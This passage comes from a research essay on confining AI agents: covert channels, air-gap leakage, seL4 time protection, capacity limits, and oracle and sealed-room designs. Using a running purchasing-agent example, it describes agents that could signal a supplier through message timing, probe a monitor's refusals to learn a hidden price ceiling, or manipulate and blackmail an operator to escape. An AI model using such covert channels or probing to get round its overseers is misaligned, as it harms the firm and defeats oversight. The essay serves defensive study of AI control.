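An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic needs very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected how well their attack would work if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This estimate is uncertain because it means only that no false alarm occurred in the test. Even if the test had used all 11,716 ordinary questions, a single false alarm would have cut the share of correct alerts from 100% to about 19%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. However, more training data improved the attack, and they did not test longer conversations, which probably leak more.

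The models were not signalling to anyone, so this was a side channel. An agent that can choose the length of its replies could use the same sizes to signal deliberately, including to an eavesdropper it isn't writing to.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three partial remedies. Adding random text to each piece lowered one model's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, though they judged that this probably makes the attack impractical with current methods. Sending five tokens at a time lowered another model's score from 98.2% to 94.8%, but removed most of the risk for several others. Inserting fake packets lowered the score by 4.8 points and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while some other providers had declined or not replied.

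### Signals from machines with no network

Some organisations keep sensitive computers off every outside network, an arrangement known as an air gap. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) collects experiments in which software on such a machine sent data to a nearby receiver through physical effects. The ranges and rates below come from that survey.

| Source of the signal | Range | Rate | What hinders it |
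|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-activity light | About 30 m | 120 bits per second to a phone camera, up to 4,000 to a light sensor | Blocking the line of sight |
| Infrared lamp on a security camera | Tens of metres, or more with a sensitive receiver | 20 bits per second | Blocking the line of sight |
| Radio waves from a graphics card | 1–7 m | 100–400 bits per second | A metal enclosure |
| Radio waves from the memory bus | 1–1.5 m | 1–2 bits per second | A metal enclosure |
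| Magnetic field of the processor | 1–1.5 m | About 40 bits per second | Distance, but not a metal enclosure |
| Noise from the power supply | 2.5–5 m | Up to 50 bits per second | Distance and background noise |
| Noise from a cooling fan | Up to 8 m | 900 bits per hour | Distance and background noise |
| Current in the power line | The length of the line | 10 bits per second | Guarding the wiring |
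| Heat | 40 cm | 8 bits per hour | Moving other computers away |

At these rates, a fan would need about 17 minutes to send a 256-bit encryption key, and heat would need 32 hours. Real conditions are usually worse than in the experiments, which assume that nothing interferes with the signal. The experiments also assume that the attacker has already installed malware on the isolated machine and has a receiver within range.

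An untrusted agent that can run its own code on the machine already meets the first of those conditions. The second is harder, because somebody has to place the receiver and know how to interpret the signal. But the receiver can be an ordinary phone. Park and colleagues note that secure sites typically allow phones if the camera and Wi-Fi are off.

Researchers disagree about how easily people would notice a computer leaking data through its lights. *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems*, a review of signalling inside and between chips, considers it very unlikely that flashing lights and a hidden camera would both go unnoticed in a secure setting. Park and colleagues agree about keyboard lights, which rarely blink, but rate signals from the disk light as hard to detect because it flickers constantly in normal use. They seem right about the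 disk light, but someone might still notice the camera pointed at it.

### Two circuits that used physics nobody had planned for

A defender can block only the physical effects they have listed, and optimisation sometimes finds effects that no engineer has listed. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip whose cells can be rewired by loading new settings. The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. This is hard because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasts about 100,000 times as long or more.

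Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design the circuit. It began with 50 random configurations, tried each one on the real chip, and bred the next generation mostly from the better ones, with random changes. No configuration in the first generation could do the task, but by about generation 4,100 the best circuit did it perfectly.

Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and found that 32 did. Some of these had no connection on the wiring diagram through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when they were fixed. One cell's output was connected to nothing, but fixing it severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

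*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell used a similar method to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steady, repeating signal, from ten transistors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they were using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

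The scoring allowed this. Steady oscillation almost never arises by chance in a network of transistors, so Layzell had rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution a starting point. The test also lasted only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were stable for that long. Some other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and others stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

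Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because programmers simulate only the interactions they consider relevant. When Bird and Layzell simulated one of the successful oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they expected, it did not oscillate. Even the people who built the equipment could not make the complete list of channels that Lampson called for.

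Neither experiment shows that today's AI agents exploit physics in this way. In both, the algorithm could rewire the hardware directly, and Thompson's tested about 250,000 configurations on one physical chip. A language model's training mostly scores text and the results of software actions, so a faint electrical effect in one server has little chance of influencing the score. The evolved circuits were also fragile. Thompson's made errors when the chip was about eight degrees cooler than during evolution, and it performed about 7% worse in another corner of the same chip. The radio received a signal rather than sending one, so it revealed an unlisted input.

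The experiments show that a system can use an unplanned channel without intending to, if doing so improves its score. That would matter if developers trained agents to control hardware directly, for example to tune chips or laboratory equipment. Current agents would more plausibly learn about such channels by reading about air-gap experiments than discover them by trial and error.

### Shielding and constant-rate output

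The simplest physical defence is to block the signal between the machine and the receiver. A Faraday cage, a closed metal enclosure, blocks radio waves. Walls and covered lights block optical signals, and many secure sites ban loudspeakers. Each measure works against only one kind of signal. A computer without speakers can still make sound with its fans, and Park and colleagues report that low-frequency magnetic fields pass through a Faraday cage. A computer inside a cage also needs power, and the power line can carry a signal out. Distance helps against every channel in the table except the power line and, if the receiver has good optics, light.

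Shielding can't stop information from leaving through a cable that the machine needs for its work. For encrypted replies, the strong defence is constant-rate output, which makes the traffic look the same whatever the reply says. Suppose the firm allows 30 seconds for each reply and sends a 500-byte packet every tenth of a second. Each packet contains text if the agent has some ready, and filler if it doesn't. Every reply then takes 30 seconds and 300 packets, whether the agent wrote one line or a page, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from the number, size or timing of the packets.

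With this method, even a one-line answer takes up 150 kilobytes and a full half-minute on the connection. A reply that doesn't fit in one block has to wait for another, and the number of blocks then reveals something about the reply's length. McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets because constant timing would slow down delivery to users. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a firm that distrusts its agent may accept the delay.

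Random noise is a less demanding but weaker defense. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes a hypothetical noisy channel that delivers one bit every 17 minutes, with a 25% chance that each bit is wrong. A spy who repeatedly sent the answer to a yes-or-no question over this channel could make the receiver 99% sure of it in about five hours.

### Separate hardware

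Proctor and Neumann wanted to remove covert channels from military computers entirely. One design they described does this by giving each security level its own machine with no electronic connection to the others, so a program at one level can't slow down a program at another. But people then have to carry data between the machines or retype it, and Proctor and Neumann warned that complicated procedures would lead to frequent accidents. They preferred networks in which every processor works at a single level and only specially designed disks and network units handle several.

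For the purchasing agent, this would mean running on its own server. An extra server is far less trouble for a firm than it was for a military site in 1992, and it removes the neighbouring program that could read the agent's load. Information could still leak through the agent's replies and physical emissions.

### Time protection in seL4

Where programs have to share a processor, the operating system can try to stop each one from affecting the others' speed. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, designed such a system for seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. (A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware.) The programs belong to separate security domains that take turns, and protection works in four steps:

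1. The kernel divides the larger caches into sections and gives each domain memory that uses only its own section, so no domain can push another's data out.
2. Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel also leaves traces in the caches when it runs.
3. At the end of a domain's turn, the processor resets the small caches, the branch predictors and everything else inside the core that remembers past activity.
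4. The kernel then waits until a fixed moment before the next domain starts.

The wait is necessary because the length of the reset can leak information. If the reset takes 20 microseconds after light activity and 60 after heavy activity, the next program could learn from its starting time how busy the last one was. The kernel therefore always waits until 60 microseconds have passed. This also answers Lipner's objection about clocks outside the system, at least for the effect of one program on another. If the turns have fixed lengths and always start on schedule, a person with a watch sees the same timing whatever the neighbouring program did.

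Ge tested the design on ordinary Arm and x86 processors. It was largely effective and added little overhead, but Buckley and colleagues report that those chips contained hidden state that no available instruction could reset. Researchers then added a reset instruction to a simple open-source processor. The instruction increased the chip's area by 0.4% and took no longer than clearing the cache. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) extended the method to a more complex processor that runs instructions out of order, and measured a 1.0% slowdown.

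That is far from the unreasonable penalty Lipner expected, but the 1.0% excludes the processor time wasted when a domain has nothing to do in its turn. The Multics engineers faced the same waste.

### What the proofs cover

The original proofs for seL4 showed that it has no storage channels, but they did not model time. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof for timing was possible if the hardware met a stated contract. Buckley and colleagues produced much of that proof in 2023.

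The main difficulty was that nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly what a processor does. It may reorder instructions, and it controls what is dropped from a full cache. The model therefore overestimates memory access by listing every address the kernel might touch at each step, and the proof covers every possible order of access to those addresses. The tool models behind the Airlock take a similar approach.

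The theorem applies to a kernel that already keeps secrets out of its ordinary state, touches only the running domain's share of memory apart from a little shared kernel data, and switches between domains correctly. In such a kernel, no other domain's secret reaches any part of the processor's state that the running domain can observe, including the exact time. A computer checked the proof, but in 2023 Buckley and colleagues had not yet finished connecting it to the proofs of seL4 itself.

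The result also depends on several properties of the chip:

- Only one core is in use, and it runs one program at a time.
- The processor can reset all the hidden state inside the core.
- The outer caches divide cleanly, so the time needed to reach one domain's data never depends on another's.
- Engineers know the longest time that a reset and a switch can take.

Most servers have many cores, so the first condition alone excludes the way firms normally run them. Buckley and colleagues also leave out the memory controller, the shared connections between cores, and all physical emissions such as heat, power and sound.

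Engineers can try to prove that a chip design has the properties it needs instead of trusting the manufacturer. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that, in a processor's detailed design, only the program events listed in a contract may affect timing. The proof can be combined with proofs about software, so that neither the design nor the contract has to be taken on trust. This is an advance for programs that try to protect their own secrets. It offers less protection against deliberate signalling, because if the contract allows the number of instructions to affect timing, an agent can still signal by running more of them.

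Such proofs also describe a chip as logic. Thompson's cells influenced the output even though the logical design had no path from them to it, so a proof about that design would have missed the connection. The logical description is much more reliable for ordinary chips, which use a clock and strict design rules to suppress such effects, but these chips still emit heat and radio waves.

For an AI agent, the most restrictive condition in the seL4 work may be that domains must be completely isolated from one another. Buckley and colleagues leave controlled communication to future work, and the purchasing agent needs it to send orders and memos. Time protection could stop the agent from signalling through the processor's caches, but the firm would still have to fix the size and timing of everything the agent is allowed to send.

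## Does limiting a channel's capacity limit the harm?

A firm that cannot fix the size and timing of everything its agent sends can still limit how much information gets out. Lampson suggested this as a less demanding alternative for covert channels, and the US government later quantified the idea. Whether such limits protect anyone depends on how much harm a few bits of information can do.

### The official limits

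The US Department of Defense published its standard for secure computers as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. One of its chapters, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three speeds:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel is "high", and it does not seem appropriate to call the system secure.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
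- Above 0.1 bits per second, the system should, wherever possible, be able to record the channel's use.

The first figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and the guideline's reasoning was that a secure computer should not leak data as fast as ordinary equipment normally sends it. The lower figures were a compromise between security and performance, since slow channels are built deep into most systems and removing them can slow everyone's work. Millen points out in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the terminals were teletypes, which soon became rare, while some nearly unavoidable hardware channels came to run at thousands of bits per second.

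A 1993 government guide in the series called *The Rainbow Books* acknowledges that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. It compares two systems to show why one limit cannot suit both. The first holds 10,000 secret satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark, would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and auditors would probably notice before many more leaked. The second system produces 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to ignore under the Orange Book, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this system, so that each key expires before all of it leaks.

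Proctor and Neumann objected to the whole approach. They found it hard to believe that many security officers worry about how quickly a secret gets out rather than whether it does. They accepted slow channels mainly for secrets that expire, such as tactical plans that nobody needs to protect after the battle.

### Estimating the capacity of a noisy channel

Engineers have to work out how much a channel can carry before they can apply such a limit. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a database with copies at several levels of secrecy. When a user without clearance proposes an update, it fails if any user with clearance refuses it, and the proposer is not told who refused. A spy among the cleared users can therefore send the proposer a 1 by refusing or a 0 by accepting. The 1 always gets through, but if the spy accepts and someone else refuses, the proposer reads the 0 as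 a 1.

Let X be what the spy sends and Y what the proposer sees. The capacity is

C = max [H(Y) − H(Y | X)],

where H(Y) is the entropy of what the proposer sees, H(Y | X) is the part of it that comes from noise, and the maximum is over every mix of 0s and 1s the spy might send.

Suppose other users turn half of the spy's 0s into 1s, and the spy sends a 0 in 40% of votes. The proposer then sees a 0 in 20% of votes, which gives H(Y) = 0.72 bits. The 1s arrive without error, and each 0 is equally likely to arrive as a 0 or a 1, so the noise is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.32 bits per vote, which is the channel's capacity because no other mix of 0s and 1s gives a higher rate.

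Defenders could reduce this by making every user refuse at random more often, but honest updates would fail more often too. With 13 other cleared users, the formulas in Moskowitz and Kang's example give these results:

| Chance that each user refuses | Capacity per vote | Average tries before an honest update succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 bits | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
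| 20% | 0.03 bits | 28 |

Adding noise does not always slow a system much. *The Rainbow Books* reports that blurring the clock that programs can read, which weakens many timing channels at once, slowed one system by only 5% to 6%.

A channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a noiseless channel whose first use takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four, and so on. Capacity is an average over unlimited time, and here it is zero because each bit takes twice as long as the last. Yet the first four bits get through in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of time. They therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity, which states what length of message a system may leak, how quickly, and how accurately. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small,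 fixed leak would compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak would.

### A secret too big to leak

Capacity limits work best on large secrets. A one-terabyte model file contains 8 trillion bits. Leaking it at one bit per second would take about 254,000 years. Even at 100 bits per second, which the Orange Book calls "high", it would take more than 2,500 years.

No company could serve customers at those speeds, but developers apply the same principle at higher ones. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief has to move an unusual amount of data, which gives security staff a chance to notice and block it. Rinberg and colleagues' check on servers' replies stretched a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. They argue that a leak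 lasting months or years may not matter, because the model could have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. That seems reasonable, since developers now release new models every few months.

The same limit does little to protect a small secret on the same server. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested another check of this kind and found that some attacks sending a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection over 250 replies. They conclude that holding leaks to such rates could slow the theft of a model enough to protect it, but would not protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the terabyte file would take about 270 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500, or a few long replies.

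### The strategic confinement problem

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt argues that the gap between the number of bits leaked and the harm they cause becomes much more serious when the confined program can reason about what to leak. He starts from Lampson's example of a customer, a service and a bill. Suppose the routine that writes the bill is inside an old proprietary program, and the customer can check only that the total looks plausible. The customer can then no longer mask the channel by calculating the bill. The only remaining guarantee is that leakage can't exceed the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of bills.

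Now suppose that the service and its owner are strategic, meaning that each can reason about what the other will do. They also know many of the same things about the world, including which facts about a customer would be most damaging. This gives them what economists call Schelling points, choices that people settle on without discussion because they stand out. For example, both can work out that the fact worth sending is whether the customer is about to default on a loan. The service can then send only the answer, which may take a single bit, without using any of the channel to explain what the message is about.

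Schroeder de Witt accepts that the limit on leakage is still correct. What fails is the step from "few bits can leak" to "little harm can follow". He argues that this step needs at least one of three further facts:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared background that would make a harmful fact stand out to both of them.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

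Ordinary capacity limits often meet the third condition when the harm depends on many bits, as with the model file, but rarely when it depends on one yes-or-no fact, such as a diagnosis or membership of a protected group.

He expects systems of AI agents to fail the other two conditions as well. Nobody has a complete specification of what a trained model will do. Agents trained together can settle on any of many equally good conventions, and an outsider who cannot repeat the training cannot predict which.

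### One signal to a supplier

The purchasing agent example shows how much a single bit can cost. Suppose a supplier would make a profit of €15,000 by quoting €100,000 for a contract, and €25,000 by quoting €110,000. The supplier is sure the firm would accept the lower price, but thinks there is only a 50% chance it would accept the higher one. The higher quote is therefore worth 0.5 × €25,000 = €12,500 on average, so the supplier quotes €100,000.

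The agent has read the manager's instructions and knows whether the firm would pay more. It sends its enquiry in the morning if the firm would and in the afternoon if it wouldn't. If the supplier understands the signal, it raises the price whenever the enquiry comes in the morning. That costs the firm €10,000 half the time, or €5,000 on average.

The firm responds by delaying messages at random, so that the signal is wrong 25% of the time. The channel's capacity drops from 1 bit to 0.19 bits per message, a cut of 81%. At one message a day, the channel would need more than 100 billion years to leak the model file. But after an apparent yes, the supplier thinks there is a 75% chance that the firm will accept the higher price. That makes the higher quote worth €18,750 on average, so the supplier still raises the price. The average overcharge falls only from €5,000 to €3,750, a cut of 25%, and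 the supplier now sometimes asks for more than the firm will pay.

To make the supplier ignore the signal, the firm has to make it wrong at least 40% of the time, which leaves a capacity of about 0.03 bits. Even that works only if the agent cannot repeat the signal until the supplier is sure. The example also suggests that the third condition is too weak if read as a target. A channel of 0.19 bits is well below the 1 bit of entropy in the supplier's question, yet three-quarters of the overcharge remains. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt writes that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which is stricter and seems the better standard.

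The second condition is harder to judge. Any supplier would want to know the firm's highest price, so the choice of fact is obvious, but a morning enquiry doesn't naturally mean yes. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably converge on the same choices in coordination games. He also cites preliminary work suggesting that agents coordinate on a hidden scheme more reliably when they have shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge. A stranger may therefore not understand an agent's signal, but a regular supplier could learn the code by trying a higher price after each kind of enquiry.

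### Is this only compression?

The sender and receiver's shared knowledge works as a codebook, so a short message can stand for a long one. Information theory has always allowed for this, and one objection is that the argument describes nothing more than good compression. Schroeder de Witt agrees in one sense, but he is concerned with how the agents decide what the compressed message should keep. They preserve whatever will have the largest consequences, whereas ordinary compression is designed to preserve as much of the original as possible.

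He also acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow already measure a leak by its usefulness to an attacker instead of counting bits. He claims the difference is that those researchers specify in advance what the attacker finds useful, while strategic agents can choose this for themselves, using background knowledge that the overseer may not have.

The novelty is still smaller than the note suggests. Proctor and Neumann warned in 1992 that a leak could be serious if one crucial yes-or-no answer was enough to compromise a system. The person who wrote a program might also prefer to leak a credit score over a random fragment of a record, even if the specified program itself has no reason to, as Schroeder de Witt writes. A dishonest programmer in 1973 could have built a service to leak exactly one damaging fact, but had to choose the fact before seeing the data and agree on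 a code with the receiver. A capable agent could read the files first, pick the most damaging fact, and rely on the receiver to guess what the message meant.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a few bits can convey when the sender and receiver share background. In an experiment, a small language model tried to solve a problem, wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revised it using a larger model's answers. Only the ten answers had to pass between them, because the larger model can run a copy of the smaller one to reproduce its questions. Of the problems that the small model had failed but the larger one could solve, this fixed 23% to 72% in the easier tests and 7% to 38% in the harder ones.

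However, the small model fixed nearly as many problems when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement did not come from the ten bits. The larger model's answers added at most about nine percentage points in any test, and in two tests they did slightly worse than the small model's own. The larger model had also seen the correct solutions. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that ten bits can transfer much ability, though it shows that two parties with the same model can leave most of a conversation unsaid.

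Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as models improve. Better monitors can read messages more accurately and cut capacity further, but an agent can still use the remaining capacity to send the most harmful fact it has. He therefore recommends designing systems so that leaks nobody can rule out cannot cause unacceptable harm.

### What a refusal tells the agent

An agent may be able to learn the firm's highest price from the monitor even if the firm withholds it. Suppose a gate checks draft contracts against a confidential price ceiling, which the agent knows is between €100,000 and €120,000. The agent submits a draft at €110,000. If the gate refuses it, the ceiling is lower; if the gate passes it, the ceiling is at least that high. The agent can keep halving the range by pricing each new draft at the midpoint of what remains, so after five drafts it knows the ceiling to within €625.

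*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes this kind of leak in agents that use tools. A monitor may correctly stop an agent from reading a protected record, but the refusal can reveal that the record exists and is sensitive. The agent can later pass that on in a message that contains nothing from the record. A monitor that tracks only data returned by successful requests will not connect the message to the refusal. Although one refusal may reveal little, an agent can use a series of them to work out what a system protects.

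A limit on outgoing bits does not cover this, because the information flows from the monitor to the agent. The firm can limit the number of drafts instead. With three attempts, the agent can divide the €20,000 range into at most eight parts, so it learns the ceiling only to within about €2,500. Wording every refusal the same way also helps, since "too expensive" reveals more than "refused". Chinaei proposes that the monitor record each refusal and treat what the agent does next as possibly influenced by it. This rule is deliberately cautious and will sometimes flag harmless actions, because nobody can directly observe whether a refusal changed the model's reasoning.

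Refusals are hard to avoid altogether. A gate that never refused anything would reveal nothing, but it would also protect nothing.

### Do bits measure persuasion?

A channel's capacity is the most a receiver could learn from it using the best possible code. The manager who reads the agent's memo has no code and has not agreed to help. Schroeder de Witt's second condition still gives the firm little protection, because the manager and the agent share a language and a subject, which is all the agent needs to argue openly. The manager can at least doubt the memo, while an accomplice with a code would have no reason to doubt the agent's message.

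The number of bits an agent can send through a channel is a poor guide to how much is at stake. Suppose a person reads an agent's memo and then decides whether to sign a purchase. The decision has only two outcomes, so it can reflect at most one bit of what the agent wrote, however long the memo is. That limit is the same whether the purchase is a box of paper or a three-year contract.

Bit counts are also a poor guide to how persuasive a message is. In information theory, the less predictable a message is, the more information it carries. If the agent writes "the offer ends on Friday" every morning, the manager soon expects it, so each new reminder carries almost no information, but the pressure may still build. A page of random digits carries far more information than a memo of the same length, but it wouldn't persuade anyone. Quantity does matter to some extent, as the debating experiments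 with shorter, slower messages showed.

A very tight limit can help for a different reason. Three bits are enough to choose one of eight messages. If the firm writes all eight, the agent can only choose among them, and the firm can read the whole list and work out what would happen if the agent picked the worst message every time. The firm loses this protection if the agent writes the messages in advance, because each can then be as manipulative as the agent likes. The number of bits is the same either way, so the protection comes from the firm's control over the list, which is a form of Lampson's masking.

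Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues suggest a more flexible version, in which the most capable model gives only yes-or-no answers and a less capable one writes everything the user reads. The stronger model could then no longer choose the wording or overwhelm a reader with claims. They have not tested this on advice and expect it to work quite differently there, because advice often has no clear right answer. The weaker model might ask whether the supplier's late deliveries should affect the decision, and a false "no" would be enough to keep them out of the memo.

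## Which channels could be mediated in principle, and at what price?

A firm that wants more than a limit on bits could try to seal its agent off completely. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this idea for AI in general in 2010. Developers would create an AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, study it there, and give it access to the real world only if they judged it safe. Chalmers concluded that a leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI must affect people somehow to be useful. People must at least observe it, and doing so lets information out of the simulated world.

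Chalmers thought such a leak would be enough for an AI far more intelligent than people to escape. If the AI could talk to its keepers, it could describe the diseases it would cure if they let it out. If it could not talk but had read human texts, it could predict how observers would react and behave accordingly. Developers would therefore have to keep information about people from leaking in, and even the design of the simulated world might contain clues. Developers of today's language models have already given up this protection by training them on vast amounts of human writing. Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems because even an imperfect barrier gives some protection.

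A system must have some effects to be useful. Whether a small effect lets an AI escape depends on what the effect is and whether the AI has any reason to try. Some designs let the caller fix the possible effects in advance, while others leave a channel open but remove the AI's incentive to exploit it.

### Answers that the caller fixes

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. It makes the worst-case assumption that at least one message an oracle could send would get people to release it. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle cannot send such a message because it has to choose from a list of answers the caller has approved, much as in Lampson's masking.

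The caller asks a question, acts on the answer, rewards the oracle based on the outcome, and ends the episode. The oracle must be built to optimize only for the reward for that one answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many individually harmless answers.

Two oracles could do the same by working together. Suppose the caller trusts any message of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. If one oracle supplies the first 5 bits and another supplies the rest, together they can send a 10-bit message that nobody has judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding one half of the answer before asking for the other. If nobody can judge half an answer, the caller should not split the question.

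Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If it names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy that share and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. They also suggest a way to judge advice that has no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund. The caller funds both the recommended project and one picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The purchasing firm could test suppliers this way, but half of its trial orders would go to a supplier picked at random.

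Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, points out that when a problem has a single answer that a computer can verify, the caller can ask an untrusted AI for it and read the answer only if it passes the check. Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), imagines a genie that hates its owner and can speak only through a filter that the owner controls.

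Suppose the firm wants to know whether its eight suppliers can serve every branch for less than €90,000 a month. It writes the requirements in a formal language, and the agent submits a delivery plan. A small trusted program checks the plan and returns only "yes" or "not shown" to the manager. If the program is sound, a "yes" is true even if the agent is hostile. The agent can influence the answer only by withholding a plan it has found.

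A manager who has to organise the deliveries needs the plan itself, not just a "yes". If the program releases the plan and 1,000 plans would pass, the agent can convey about 10 bits of information by choosing among them. The firm can remove that choice by asking for the cheapest plan, with ties broken alphabetically and a proof that no other plan is cheaper. If the resulting plan makes drivers work 20-hour shifts, the firm left out a requirement, because only one plan met its conditions and the agent could not choose a worse one.

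This design comes about as close as any to complete mediation of what an agent tells people, because the checkpoint is small and does not have to judge anyone's motives. But few of the firm's questions can be written as statements for a proof checker. The firm could check prices and delivery times this way, but not whether a supplier is honest.

### A sealed room with the operator inside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a setup in which the AI can write freely to an operator who is locked in a room with its computer. The AI writes messages on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode and gives the AI zero reward for every remaining step. The door opens only after the episode has ended.

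The AI chooses its messages to maximise its reward in the current episode and ignores later episodes. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot act there until the rewards are final. Gaining power outside would therefore not increase the AI's reward for the current episode.

The AI also has to believe this, and it forms its beliefs from experience. Cohen and colleagues describe how it might mistakenly believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief has predicted every past reward as well as the true one. The AI could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the memory.

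To rule out such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues make the AI favour world-models that need little memory to compute what happens during an episode. A world-model that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make the weight 1,024 times smaller. A world-model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need extra cells, so it should get less weight than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens.

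They call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem states that

P(from some episode onwards, the AI always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0.

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The AI's initial set of world-models includes the true one.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one.
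- Nobody tampers with the computer.

The second assumption is the least certain. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from ten simulated tasks, in which successful programs tended to use larger networks when the task had more variables. This is very weak evidence about models of a room and the world around it.

The true model can treat the outside as frozen only if the room really is sealed, so Cohen and colleagues also sketch a building to seal it. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and another concrete box inside a Faraday cage, and types by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, killing the operator. The hardest part to seal is the solid support that holds up the inner box, because vibrations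 can travel through it. They also consider neutrinos as a possible channel, but a human body blocks only about one every few years. They think a large company could afford such a building.

Even if every assumption holds, the AI can still affect the outside world. The theorem removes only its incentive to do so. If the purchasing manager reads the AI's memo in the room, then leaves and signs a three-year contract, the memo has affected the world as much as any other memo could. The theorem implies only that the AI did not choose its words to bring about the contract.

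The AI did choose them to earn a high reward before the door opened, when nobody could yet know how the supplier would perform. Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI therefore has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover a bad answer, learn from it, and ask the AI in a later episode for the best argument against its next proposal. That works only for mistakes people survive and notice. A convincing but faulty design for a chemical plant could kill people even if the AI had no interest in the plant.

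They take blackmail more seriously. The AI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They reply that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But an operator who does not know which action would carry out the threat would have to ignore everything the AI had written, which would waste the session.

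The guarantee also does not cover early episodes, though Cohen and colleagues expect that, long before the AI knows enough to make plans for the outside, it will have learned that rewards stop when the door opens. No real computer could run the algorithm, because it has to compare an enormous set of possible worlds, and they present the result as a theoretical step towards practical designs. The part a firm can use today is the arrangement of the room, in which the firm rates the advice before acting on it and does not let later events change the rating. The drawback is that the agent never learns whether its advice worked.

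### Predictions for a world in which nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can learn from real outcomes. Before anyone sees an answer, a random event decides whether people will read it. Usually the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down, and people then read the answer. In an occasional "erasure", nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by using the answer to manipulate people.

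In the experiment, an oracle predicts the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o*, or 4.2 + 0.6*o*, when people read a prediction of *o*.

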